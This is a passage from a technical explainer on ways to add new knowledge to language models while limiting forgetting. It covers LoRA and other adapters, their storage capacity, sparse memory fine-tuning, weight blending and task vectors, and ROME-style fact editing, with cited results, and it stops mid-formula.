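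The finished adapter is a small file. One for Llama 3.1 8B might have 44 million numbers and take up about 90 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model. A server can keep one copy of the model and many adapters in memory, and use different adapters for different customers at the same time. A law firm could train one for each client and load it only for staff who may see that client's files.

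### From bottleneck adapters to LoRA

Houlsby and colleagues introduced the bottleneck adapter in 2019. It is a small network inserted into each layer of the model. If the layer produces a list h of 4,096 numbers for a token, the adapter changes it to

h + U f(D h)

The matrix D shrinks the list to a bottleneck of, say, 512 numbers. The function f is a simple step such as setting negative numbers to zero, and the matrix U expands the result back to 4,096 numbers. Training changes only D and U, which together have 2 × 4,096 × 512, or about 4.2 million, numbers per layer. The drawback is that the model has to do these extra calculations in every layer each time it runs.

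LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids the extra step by working on the matrices the model already has. Each of these matrices, W, turns a list of numbers x into another list, Wx. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

Suppose W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the rank r is 16. Then A is 16 by 4,096, and B is 4,096 by 16. Each has 65,536 numbers, so training changes 131,072 numbers, 0.8% as many as the 16.8 million in W. The product BA has the same dimensions as W, so a developer can add it to W after training, and the model then runs as fast as before.

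The case r = 1 shows what the two matrices do. A is then a single row a, B is a single column b, and the adapter changes the output by

α (a · x) b

The dot product a · x measures how well the input matches one pattern, and the output moves in the direction b in proportion to that match. In the pump manual example, a might match text about the F-20 filter, and b might make "90" more likely. A rank of 16 allows 16 such pairs in each matrix, though a real adapter spreads a fact over many matrices.

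B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before when training begins. The constant α is often 32, and dividing it by r lets about the same learning rate work for every rank. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times that for full fine-tuning.

LoRA saves less computation than memory. For a matrix with N rows and columns, full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiply-and-add steps per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the error back to earlier layers, and N² to work out how each weight should change. LoRA replaces the last N² steps with 6Nr steps on A and B. With N = 4,096 and r = 16, it takes 67% as many steps as full fine-tuning.

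Rakotonirina and colleagues compared LoRA and bottleneck adapters with full fine-tuning on Qwen3-8B. They trained one adapter per document and loaded the right one for each question. Averaged over five tests, the model scored 24.9 before training, 64.5 with LoRA, 62.2 with bottleneck adapters and 59.8 after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning came last although it has the most room for new facts, and it did worst on tests that penalize badly formatted answers. The researchers attribute this to forgetting. Making either kind of adapter larger improved scores only up to a point.

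### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, mostly on instruction-following and reasoning data. At high ranks, LoRA lowered the loss as much per training step as full fine-tuning did.

This depended on which matrices had adapters. Each layer of a language model has an attention step and then a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately and contains most of the weights. LoRA on the attention matrices alone did worse than LoRA on the feed-forward matrices alone, even when both trained about 250 million parameters. The original LoRA paper had recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many later papers did so, which may explain some of LoRA's early poor results.

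The adapter also needs enough capacity for the data. Low-rank adapters kept up with full fine-tuning at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Their loss kept falling, but by less with each step.

These results are less encouraging for updating a model's knowledge, because instruction and reasoning data mostly teach a model how to use what it already knows. Thinking Machines Lab accepts earlier findings that LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning when training resembles pre-training, with very large datasets. Adding a year of web pages to a model is that kind of training.

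A rough calculation shows which updates should fit in an adapter. Earlier research estimated that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and ordinary text contains at most about 1 bit per token that the model couldn't already predict. By that estimate, a rank-16 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, with its 44 million weights, has room for about 88 million tokens. Three hundred hospital documents of 2,000 tokens each total 0.6 million tokens, less than 1% of that. The newest month in TiC-LM's last update supplied 1.46 billion tokens, about 17 times the adapter's estimated capacity. New names and numbers are harder to predict than ordinary text, so the real limits are lower.

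### Measuring the room in an adapter

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured this capacity directly. The researchers trained adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. Nobody can predict random tokens from general knowledge, so if a trained model needs only 100 bits to encode a sequence, the adapter must have stored the other 604. The researchers added sequences until the total number of bits stored stopped rising. The table shows results for a tiny model with 2.2 million weights.

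| What they trained | Numbers trained | Bits stored per number |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on feed-forward matrices, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on attention matrices, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |

Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per adapter parameter, and this was still rising when training stopped. The estimate of 2 bits therefore looks about right, at least for small models.

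After a small correction to the scale of the output, adapters stored slightly more on a model with random weights than on a pre-trained one. One possible reason is that an adapter first has to correct the pre-trained model's wrong predictions. Before the adapter was trained, the tiny pre-trained model needed 1,165 bits to encode a random sequence because it assigned high probability to ordinary English. The adapter had to remove 461 bits of wrong predictions before any storage could be measured. Similarly, an adapter has to correct wrong predictions when a model has learned an outdated fact.

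An adapter's capacity to store information is also a privacy risk, because people often share adapter files. Tan and colleagues planted secrets in the answers of ordinary fine-tuning examples, and the adapter stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. A hospital that trains an adapter on patient notes should protect the file as carefully as the notes.

*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found much lower limits in practice. The study trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on invented phone books and on false statements such as "Paris is in Italy". At each rank, recall held up until the data reached a certain size and then fell sharply. One rank-32 adapter couldn't hold a phone book of 64,000 tokens. That phone book contains at most about 1.1 million bits, because Llama's vocabulary allows no more than 17 bits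 per token. This is less than 1% of what the adapter should be able to store at 2 bits per number.

The most likely explanation is the length of training. Back and colleagues trained for 1,500 steps, while Tan and colleagues trained the tiny model for up to 256,000 steps, with much more data in each step. That could also explain why the two teams disagree about rank. Tan and colleagues found that higher ranks stored more per number, but Back and colleagues found ranks around 4 the most efficient. A hospital would train for closer to 1,500 steps, so the lower limits are the more useful guide for it.

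The training text also mattered. Back and colleagues trained adapters on 15 recent research papers and had another model grade the answers from 0 to 10. Llama scored 3.2 after training on the original text, 5.9 with 40 generated questions, and 6.8 with a mixture of the original, summaries, rewrites and questions. So the advice to rewrite documents before training applies to adapters too.

Splitting the material among several adapters can overcome the limit. Eight rank-4 adapters, each trained on an eighth of the phone book, kept high accuracy where a single adapter of the same total size failed. But in this test the model always had the right adapter loaded. When software chose the adapter by comparing embeddings, as retrieval does, the model sometimes did worse on the research papers than with one adapter for all of them. With a collection of adapters, as with a document store, the answer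 therefore depends on whether the search finds the right item.

### Other answers suffer first

Pletenev et al. (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, tested how many facts an adapter can add before it harms the model's other answers. They sorted 21,036 questions by how well Llama 3.1 8B could answer them, then trained rank-1 adapters on sets of 1 to 3,000 questions that it always got wrong. The model learned nearly all of them, including 98% of the largest set. Even this small adapter had enough capacity, with room for more than 1,000 bits per fact.

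The harm began at about ten facts. Before training, the model always answered 2,732 of the questions correctly. After it learned one new fact, it could no longer answer 5 of these at all. After ten, it had lost 409, or 15%. Some of the versions trained on ten facts kept repeating a few answers, and gave "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times. After a hundred facts, the model had lost fewer answers, 314, probably because more varied examples made a single answer less likely to dominate.

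The model also originally declined to answer about 15% of the time, but after training on ten facts it never did. For a medical or legal chatbot, this could be worse than the lost facts.

These adapters were trained at a high learning rate on bare questions and answers, so a more careful developer could do better. Adding facts the model could already recall to the training data sometimes reduced the damage, as replay does. But with ten of these facts for every new one, the model learned only 48% of the 3,000 new facts in the same number of passes.

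The experiment shows a weakness in the case for adapters. Freezing the original weights guarantees that the developer can recover the old model, but the model may still behave differently while the adapter is loaded. LoRA adds BA x to the output for every input, including inputs unrelated to the new facts.

### Training only the slots a fact uses

A memory layer uses different weights for different inputs. It replaces the feed-forward step in one layer with a large table of slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, the model compares a query with the keys, picks the slots that match best, and takes a weighted average of their values. This resembles attention, but the keys and values are trained weights instead of being computed from the prompt.

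Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a million slots. Lin was also the first author of the Active Reading paper. Each token reads 32 slots in each of four parallel lookups. Training all the slots that a new text reads still caused severe forgetting, because some of them help with grammar or other general tasks. The researchers therefore gave each slot a score:

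score = (share of this batch's reads that go to the slot) × log( (N + 1) / (n + 1) )

N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and n is the number of those that read the slot. If all 1,000 read it, the logarithm is zero and the slot can't score high however often the new text uses it. If only 9 read it, the logarithm is about 4.6. Search engines use the same formula, called TF-IDF, to find the words that set a document apart. The training program then changes only the values of the highest-scoring slots, 500 of them in the main test.

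Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, with a batch of paraphrases for each. They then tested it on Natural Questions, a set of unrelated factual questions. Its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods. The pattern was the same when the model learned from Wikipedia passages rewritten by Active Reading, with sparse memory fine-tuning training 10,000 memory slots at each step.

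Learning one fact at a time without replay is a hard test for LoRA, and a developer with a few hundred documents would shuffle them. The three methods also used different optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Lin and colleagues report that their method still forgot less when all three used the same optimizer, so the difference in optimizers doesn't explain the result.

The larger obstacle is that most existing models have no memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to a model that has already finished pre-training and reports fast learning with little forgetting. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) does the same with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and medical exam questions. Scores on two tests of older knowledge changed by no more than about one point,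 but the model gained only 2.5 points on the exam, less than with LoRA or full fine-tuning. None of these studies tested the method on a large model, and Lin and colleagues leave skills such as coding to future work.

### Generating an adapter from a document

Training an adapter takes minutes or longer for every document. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, instead trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, that reads a document and produces the adapter's numbers in one pass. They used the same kind of distillation as for Cartridges, except that the student has the generated adapter H(c) instead of a trained cache:

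minimize the average of D_KL( P(y | x, c) ‖ P_(θ + H(c))(y | x) )

Here c is the document, x a question, y an answer and θ the frozen weights. Cartridge training optimizes a cache for one document, while this method trains a single hypernetwork H to work for all documents, so the compute-intensive part happens only once. Charakorn and colleagues trained H on 20 million pieces of text.

The hypernetwork has 309 million parameters and produces rank-8 adapters for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. For a long document, it makes an adapter for each chunk and stacks their matrices, so five chunks give a rank of 40. In a simple test of recalling a number hidden in filler text, the method worked almost perfectly on texts of up to 40,000 tokens, although the hypernetwork had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens.

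On short Wikipedia passages, the model with a generated adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got when the passage was in the prompt. On longer documents that required combining facts, it reached 86% after a 0.2-second update, while ordinary distillation with 25 generated questions reached 75% after nearly eight minutes. Charakorn and colleagues expect ordinary distillation to overtake their method with hundreds or thousands of questions, so their method's advantage is mainly speed.

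The main tests used a 2-billion-parameter model, and further tests used models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. A hypernetwork is also built for one base model, so a developer that switches models has to train another hypernetwork. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) proposes a newer design that generates the adapters for all layers together instead of layer by layer.

Generated adapters handle changed facts particularly poorly. *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which they failed to replace facts that were strongly encoded in the model. Its own tests found that models couldn't reliably combine facts from the adapter, the original weights and the prompt. A model might therefore learn the new screening age from an adapter and still fail to apply it to a patient described in the question. Storing the adapters also becomes a problem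 when documents keep arriving. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose combining them into one adapter of fixed size.

### Making the model larger

Small adapters have too little capacity to learn a new language or a whole field of medicine. A developer can instead add many more new weights and still freeze the old ones.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE*, make the model's matrices wider. In the simplest form of this idea, each layer handles some new numbers z alongside the original numbers x, and the original part of the output becomes

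Wx + Uz

Widening keeps the original matrix W frozen and trains a new matrix U. If U starts at zero, the model initially behaves exactly as before, and the developer can control how much training changes U. Lee and colleagues describe one version that prioritizes preserving the old behavior, one that prioritizes learning, and one that selects between these priorities for each token. After training on Korean text, the widened models forgot less English than the alternatives and made competitive gains in Korean. On invented biographies, widening also avoided much of the severe forgetting that came from adding layers.

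*ADEPT* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds copies of the layers that matter least for general ability and trains those copies. Within each copy, it uses a different learning rate for the parts that matter more for general ability. In mathematics and medicine, this beat ordinary continued pre-training by up to 5.6% on the new subject and up to 5.8% on general tests, while training 15% of the parameters in less than half the time. The average gains are presumably smaller.

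Both methods make the model larger, so every answer takes more computation to generate. Their tests covered learning a language or a subject, so it is unclear whether added capacity helps replace an outdated fact that the frozen weights still contain.

### A separate model for the new knowledge

All these methods need access to the model's weights, which a business that builds on GPT-6 Astra doesn't have. *MEMO* (Quek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by training a separate, smaller memory model on the new documents. The main model can be a closed commercial one because it stays unchanged and sends queries to the memory model in ordinary text.

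Suppose a customer asks whether a pump bought four months ago needs attention. The main model might query the memory model for which filter the pump uses, then for how often to replace that filter, and work out the answer from the two replies. The memory model only has to recall facts, and the main model, which is stronger, does the reasoning.

Quek and colleagues prepare the memory model's training data in five steps. A writing model turns each passage into questions and answers, combines related ones, and rewrites or discards any that make no sense without the passage. It then writes questions that describe something and ask for its name, such as "Which filter needs replacing every 90 days?", to counter the reversal curse. Finally, it writes questions that draw on several documents, which retrieval often handles badly.

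Quek and colleagues report strong results against existing methods on three tests of difficult questions, including ones about long stories and ones that combine several facts. They also point out that a lookup takes the same amount of compute however many documents the memory model was trained on. But a model of fixed size has a fixed capacity, so a growing collection will eventually need a larger one. The memory model answers without a source passage, so the main model can't easily distinguish recalled facts from invented ones. And when a document changes, the business has to train the memory model again, with the same risk that it still gives the old answer.

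## The case for blending old and new weights

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an open-weight model on its rewritten documents. The model learns the dosing rules but gets worse at arithmetic and at following instructions. The hospital doesn't have to start again. It still has the original weights, so it can average the two versions, number by number:

θ = (1 − α) θ_old + α θ_new

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, and α is the share that comes from the new version. If a weight was 0.20 before the update and 0.30 after it, α = 0.5 gives 0.25. Setting α to 0 gives the old model, and 1 gives the new one.

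At its best, weight interpolation keeps nearly everything that fine-tuning added and most of what fine-tuning alone would have destroyed. It needs a copy of the old weights but none of the old training data. Blending takes three operations per weight, while training takes about six per weight for every token, so blending two versions of a model takes less arithmetic than training it on a single token. The blended model is the same size as the original and runs at the same speed.

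A developer can try this after any kind of fine-tuning. With LoRA, the hospital only has to multiply the added matrix BA by α.

### Why averaging two networks can work

Averaging two unrelated networks usually ruins both. For example, suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x and y, and two hidden (intermediate) units. Unit 1 computes max(0, x), unit 2 computes max(0, y), and the output is unit 1 minus unit 2. A second network has the same units in the opposite order, and its output is unit 2 minus unit 1. The two networks always give the same output. But in their average, both units compute max(0, (x + y)/2), and the output weights of +1 and −1 cancel to zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

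Two networks trained separately from random weights have this problem on a huge scale, because nothing makes unit 17 in one do the same job as unit 17 in the other. The number of ways to order the units in a layer of 4,096 has about 13,000 digits.

Fine-tuning avoids the problem because both versions start from the same weights. In a survey of blending methods, Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, call this shared start the most important condition for success. Each unit keeps roughly its old job, and the weights usually move only a short way. Song and Zheng also give a limit on the damage from an equal blend:

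loss of the blend − average loss of the two models ≤ (S/8) × ‖θ_new − θ_old‖²

S is a limit on how sharply the loss can curve, and the last term is the squared distance between the two sets of weights. If an update moves the weights twice as far, the possible damage is four times as large.

Blending old and new weights can preserve most of the performance of both models. Suppose the loss on old text is lowest at the old weights, the loss on new text is lowest at the new weights, and each rises quadratically along the line between them. At the midpoint, each loss has risen by only a quarter of its full amount, since (½)² = ¼. An equal blend therefore keeps three-quarters of the improvement on new text and avoids three-quarters of the added loss on old text.

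So a developer can blend a model with an updated version of itself, but not with a new model pre-trained from scratch.

### From WiSE-FT to PAINT

Much of the early evidence comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but its average accuracy on five related tests, which included sketches and paintings of the same kinds of objects, fell from 73.4% to 68.6%.

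An equal blend of the two versions scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the related tests, better than either version on both. The researchers called the method WiSE-FT. They found a likely reason for its success in a simpler case, where they trained only the last layer, so averaging the weights was the same as averaging the two models' scores for each category. The fine-tuned model was more confident on ordinary photographs and the original on unusual images, so the average tended to follow the model better suited to each image.

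Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, used the same formula to teach CLIP new tasks and called their version PAINT. On nine tasks where CLIP did badly, PAINT raised the accuracy of a larger CLIP model by 15 to 60 percentage points, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one point.

The table shows one of their experiments with a smaller CLIP model. The new task was reading digits in photographs of house numbers, and the old one was sorting small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks.

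| α | New task: house numbers | Old task: photographs | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 31.5% | 89.7% | 60.6% |
| 0.25 | 78.3% | 89.6% | 84.0% |
| 0.45 | 94.0% | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.5 | 95.2% | 84.4% | 89.8% |
| 0.75 | 97.0% | 70.1% | 83.6% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 97.2% | 50.4% | 73.8% |

Moving the weights a quarter of the way from their old values to their new ones brings 71% of the improvement on house numbers, with almost no loss on photographs. Over the last quarter, the model gains only 0.2 points on house numbers and loses almost 20 on photographs.

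The researchers chose α by trying values in steps of 0.05 on examples kept out of both training and the final test, and took the one with the highest average. By that rule, the best α in the table is 0.45. A hospital that cared more about old abilities could pick 0.25 without more training. The hospital can't test every old ability, but the best α was similar whichever old task the researchers used to choose it. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when no better information is available.

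Blending also helped when tasks arrived one after another. Fine-tuning the smaller model on nine tasks in turn lowered its combined score on old and new tasks by 4.6 points. When the researchers blended the weights after each task and started the next task from the blend, the score was 11 points higher. Some forgetting still built up, although less in larger models.

Replay can do better than blending when the old data is available. The researchers pre-trained a small CLIP model themselves so that they could mix its original data into the fine-tuning, and this worked better than blending. Blending did better on a CLIP model with much more pre-training, but that test probably put replay at a disadvantage. CLIP learns by comparing many images at once, and the researchers could only use much smaller batches than those used in pre-training, which lowered accuracy by itself.

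### Updates as reusable vectors

The blending formula can also be written as

θ = θ_old + α τ, where τ = θ_new − θ_old

The list of changes τ is a task vector. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) showed in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* that developers can store, add and subtract these vectors. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model's weights. The share of the model's outputs that a classifier rated toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little effect on how well the model predicted ordinary text.

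Adding the vectors for different tasks combines those skills in one model. A CLIP model that combined two image tasks kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models, and one that combined all eight tasks kept 91.2%.

Task vectors can also carry a skill from one kind of text to another. The researchers classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative without any labeled Amazon reviews, by taking a vector from labeled Yelp reviews and adding the difference between vectors from unlabeled Amazon and Yelp text. A medium-sized T5, an older Google language model, scored 92.7%, compared with 90.8% after training only on labeled Yelp reviews and 93.2% after training on labeled Amazon reviews. A developer that has updated a base model could try the same arithmetic to transfer the old model's assistant training, by adding the difference between the weights of the old assistant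 and the old base model. The review experiment is only weak evidence that this would work, since an assistant has to learn far more than one yes-or-no judgment.

#### TIES

When two updates push a weight in opposite directions, plain averaging can cancel both changes. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, found that such conflicts became more common as they combined more models. Their method, TIES, has three steps:

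1. Keep only the largest changes in each task vector, usually the top 20%, and set the others to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the changes with that sign, ignoring zeros.

Suppose three updates change a weight by +0.6, −0.1 and −0.2, and all three changes survive the first step. Their sum is +0.3, so TIES keeps only the positive change, +0.6. A plain average would give +0.1.

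On a set of language tasks, separately fine-tuned T5-Large models averaged 88.8%, and one model trained on all the tasks together scored 88.1%. Averaging the separate models' weights gave 59.6%, adding their task vectors gave 73.3%, and TIES gave 76.9%. TIES recovered much of the accuracy lost by averaging but still scored 11 points below the jointly trained model.

When used to update facts, TIES can also let an older update override a newer one, because it settles each conflict by the size of the changes, not their date.

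#### SLERP

SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line:

θ = [sin((1 − α)Ω) / sin Ω] θ_old + [sin(αΩ) / sin Ω] θ_new

Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights, treated as arrows from zero. If the arrows have equal length and are at right angles, the midpoint of a straight line between them is 71% as far from zero as either end, while the midpoint of the arc is as far from zero as the ends. *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) uses SLERP alongside TIES.

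The choice between SLERP and linear averaging should rarely matter when blending a model with its own update, because the two sets of weights point in nearly the same direction. If they are 10 degrees apart, the linear midpoint is only 0.4% closer to zero than the midpoint of SLERP's arc. SLERP also doesn't resolve conflicts between updates. When Quek and colleagues merged two memory models trained on separate documents, SLERP had the lowest accuracy of 14 results, 7.9%. TIES had the highest, 15.8%, but retraining on all the documents reached 26.9%.

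### Blending models from different years

Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) ran the experiments closest to updating a model's knowledge, in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned copies of T5 on text from single years or months, then subtracted the original weights from each copy's to get what they call time vectors. Vectors from nearby years were more alike than those from distant years, and models with less similar vectors tended to do worse on each other's years.

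This suggested that blending models from two years might suit the years in between. The researchers combined models from the first and last years of each dataset (2012 and 2016 for news, 2015 and 2020 for political texts). The table shows average results on the years in between for a T5 model with 3 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary's wording matches a reference summary, and F1 measures how accurately the model identifies political affiliation, so higher is better for both.

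| Model | News text (perplexity) | News summaries (ROUGE-L) | Political affiliation (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year only | 13.92 | 38.56 | 0.689 |
| Last year only | 13.84 | 35.09 | 0.697 |
| Equal blend | 13.77 | 38.86 | 0.777 |
| Best blend for each year | 13.75 | 40.11 | 0.794 |
| Trained on the year itself | 13.65 | 42.36 | 0.834 |

On political affiliation, the equal blend closed more than half of the gap between the better single-year model and one trained on the year being tested. The gains on news were smaller. The best blends used more of the model closer in time, which was the 2012 model for 2013 and the 2016 model for 2015. Blends of January and December models worked the same way for the months between them.

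A blend for 2014 is useful if a developer has no text from that year, but most developers want a model for today. Nylund and colleagues report improvements on later years too, using a method like the one for Amazon reviews. To update a model that summarized news from 2012, they took a vector from its labeled 2012 examples and added the difference between vectors from ordinary text of the later year and of 2012:

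τ_later ≈ α₁ τ_2012 task + α₂ τ_later text − α₃ τ_2012 text

This avoids the need to write new example summaries, but the method still needs text from the later year. None of the experiments extrapolated from an older and a newer year to a later date with no training text.

The gains on later years are also uncertain. Nylund and colleagues tried 324 combinations of the three multipliers for each later year and reported the best, so some improvement was likely by chance. Changing only α₁, which adds no information about the later year, also often improved results. On political affiliation, the smallest model didn't improve.

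Nylund and colleagues also failed to build a single model that worked well for every year. Averaging the vectors from all five years of news gave the small T5 model a perplexity of 34.70, slightly worse than the best single-year model (34.45) and much worse than a model trained on all the years together (29.17). Fabre and colleagues, who tested facts that had changed, had no success with averaging yearly versions of their models either. Nylund and colleagues didn't ask factual questions. A better score on news from 2014 doesn't show that a model can correctly answer who held an office that year, because the improvement may come from the topics and vocabulary of the time.

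### Blending during training

Blending only once, at the end of training, may not work if an update moves the weights very far. In *ORBIT*, Verma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to recommend products by predicting a shopper's next purchase as a string of new code tokens, which is very different from ordinary text. Within 2,000 training steps, the model's scores on eight language tests fell to about the level of guessing. Blending the finished model with the original didn't give good results on both recommendation and language at any α.

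ORBIT blends repeatedly instead. After each training step, it calculates the share of weights whose sign differs from the original, for example a weight that has gone from 0.2 to −0.1. If the share exceeds a limit, such as 0.75%, it averages the current and original weights equally and continues training. An earlier method, Soup-to-Go (2025), averages at fixed intervals. ORBIT's intervals grew during training and settled at around 3,000 steps.

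The table shows results for sports and outdoor products. The last column shows how often the shopper's next purchase was among the model's top ten suggestions.

| Method | Language tests | Next purchase in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.7 | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.5 | 3.8% |
| Penalty for moving away from the old weights | 15.8 | 3.5% |
| Soup-to-Go, every 2,000 steps | 30.3 | 2.2% |
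| ORBIT, 0.75% limit | 29.0 | 2.6% |

ORBIT saved about two-thirds of the language ability that ordinary fine-tuning erased and kept about two-thirds of the skill at recommending. Its lead over Soup-to-Go nearly disappeared on a 4-billion-parameter model, where ORBIT scored 47.9 on the language tests and about 2.6% on recommendations, while Soup-to-Go scored 48.1 and about 2.5%. So repeated blending seems to matter more than the rule for when to blend.

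However, the experiment may make a single blend look weaker than it is. Ordinary fine-tuning used a peak learning rate of 0.02, while ORBIT and Soup-to-Go used 0.001 and trained for up to four times as many steps. A higher learning rate usually moves the weights further, which makes a later blend less likely to work. A fairer test would also blend once after training at the lower rate.

A developer who updates a model regularly also has to decide which old weights to average with the new ones. Averaging with the same 2024 model every time will weaken what later updates added. Using the weights from the latest update instead protects the newer knowledge but lets the model drift further from the original. The method that Abbes and colleagues combined with replay also regularly replaces the old weights with more recent ones.

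### When the old and new answers conflict

One model can recognize both house numbers and cats, but a recommended screening age can't be both 50 and 40. If the old and new models give different ages, averaging their weights changes the probabilities of "50" and "40" rather than averaging the answers to 45. The result depends on how strongly each model favors its own answer.

Suppose the old model favors "50" over "40" by 999 to 1 because it read the old advice on so many pages. After a short update, the new model favors "40" by 9 to 1. The logarithms of these odds in favor of "40" are −6.9 and 2.2. If the logarithm changes in a straight line as α rises, which is roughly true for small updates, it equals

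−6.9 (1 − α) + 2.2 α

At α = 0.5 this is about −2.4, so the blend still favors "50" by more than 10 to 1. The answer switches only when α passes 0.76. For a less familiar fact, where the old weights favor the old answer by 9 to 1 and the new weights favor the new answer by 9 to 1, the switch comes at 0.5. The same α can therefore update some facts and undo the update of others, and the most widely repeated old facts are the most likely to return.

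An average score can hide this. If only 1% of the test questions are about changed facts, a blend that gets all of them wrong loses one percentage point, and the usual rule for choosing α may still select it. A hospital should test changed facts separately and may find that it needs an α close to 1, which gives up most of the protection against forgetting.

Combining many separate updates makes the problem worse. If a developer averages twelve monthly versions of a model equally, each month's changes shrink to a twelfth of their original size. If a fact appeared in only one month, the remaining change may be too small to alter the model's answer. Adding the changes at full strength avoids this dilution, but it moves the weights further from the original and makes conflicting updates more likely to interfere with one another.

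## The case for editing single facts

When the United States inaugurates a new president, the answer to "Who is the president?" changes, but almost everything else a model has learned stays true. The ideal update would change that answer within seconds and leave the rest alone. Blending can't target one fact, because a single α applies to all of them. Knowledge editing instead calculates a small change to a few of the model's matrices, aimed at one fact.

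Speed is a large part of the appeal of editing single facts. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) edited 10,000 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, in 7.4 hours, or one every 2.7 seconds. The developer doesn't need rewritten documents or old training data, only some ordinary text to compute a statistic once. The model stays the same size, and the new fact takes up no space in the prompt. If an edit turns out to be wrong, the developer can subtract it from the weights.

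### A layer as a store of keys and values

The feed-forward step in each layer uses two matrices. The first, followed by a simple function, turns the numbers for a token into a longer list, k. The second, W, turns k into another list, v = Wk, which the layer adds to the token's numbers.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat a weight matrix W as a store of facts, held as pairs of keys and values. The key k identifies a subject, and the value v contains what the model recalls about it. These aren't the keys and values used in attention. In "The president of the United States is", the key comes from "States", the last token of the subject's name, and the value helps make the president's name likely to come next. One matrix can store many such pairs because the keys of different subjects point in different directions. To change a fact, they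 change W so that the same key gives a new value.

### ROME step by step

To find a suitable layer for their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the researchers first ran the model on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then added noise to the subject's tokens so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". Next, they kept the noise but restored the original internal result for one token in one layer at a time, and measured how much of the answer's probability came back.

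They ran this test on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single result in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward steps in the middle layers contributed most of this effect, so ROME edits one of them. Its edits also worked best in the middle layers, although *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports a surprising mismatch between the layers that such tracing identifies and the layers where editing works well.

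ROME then computes a key k\* for the subject. It runs the model on about 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name and averages the keys at the last token.

To find the value v\*, the method keeps the weights fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust the layer's output until the model gives the new answer a high probability. A penalty keeps the model's predictions for "The United States is a" close to what they were, so that the model still describes the United States as a country.

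The last step changes the matrix:

new W = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The difference v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the value the editor wants and the one W now gives. C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which directions ordinary keys tend to use, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying the new W by k\* gives exactly v\*. For another subject with key k, the output changes by

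(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

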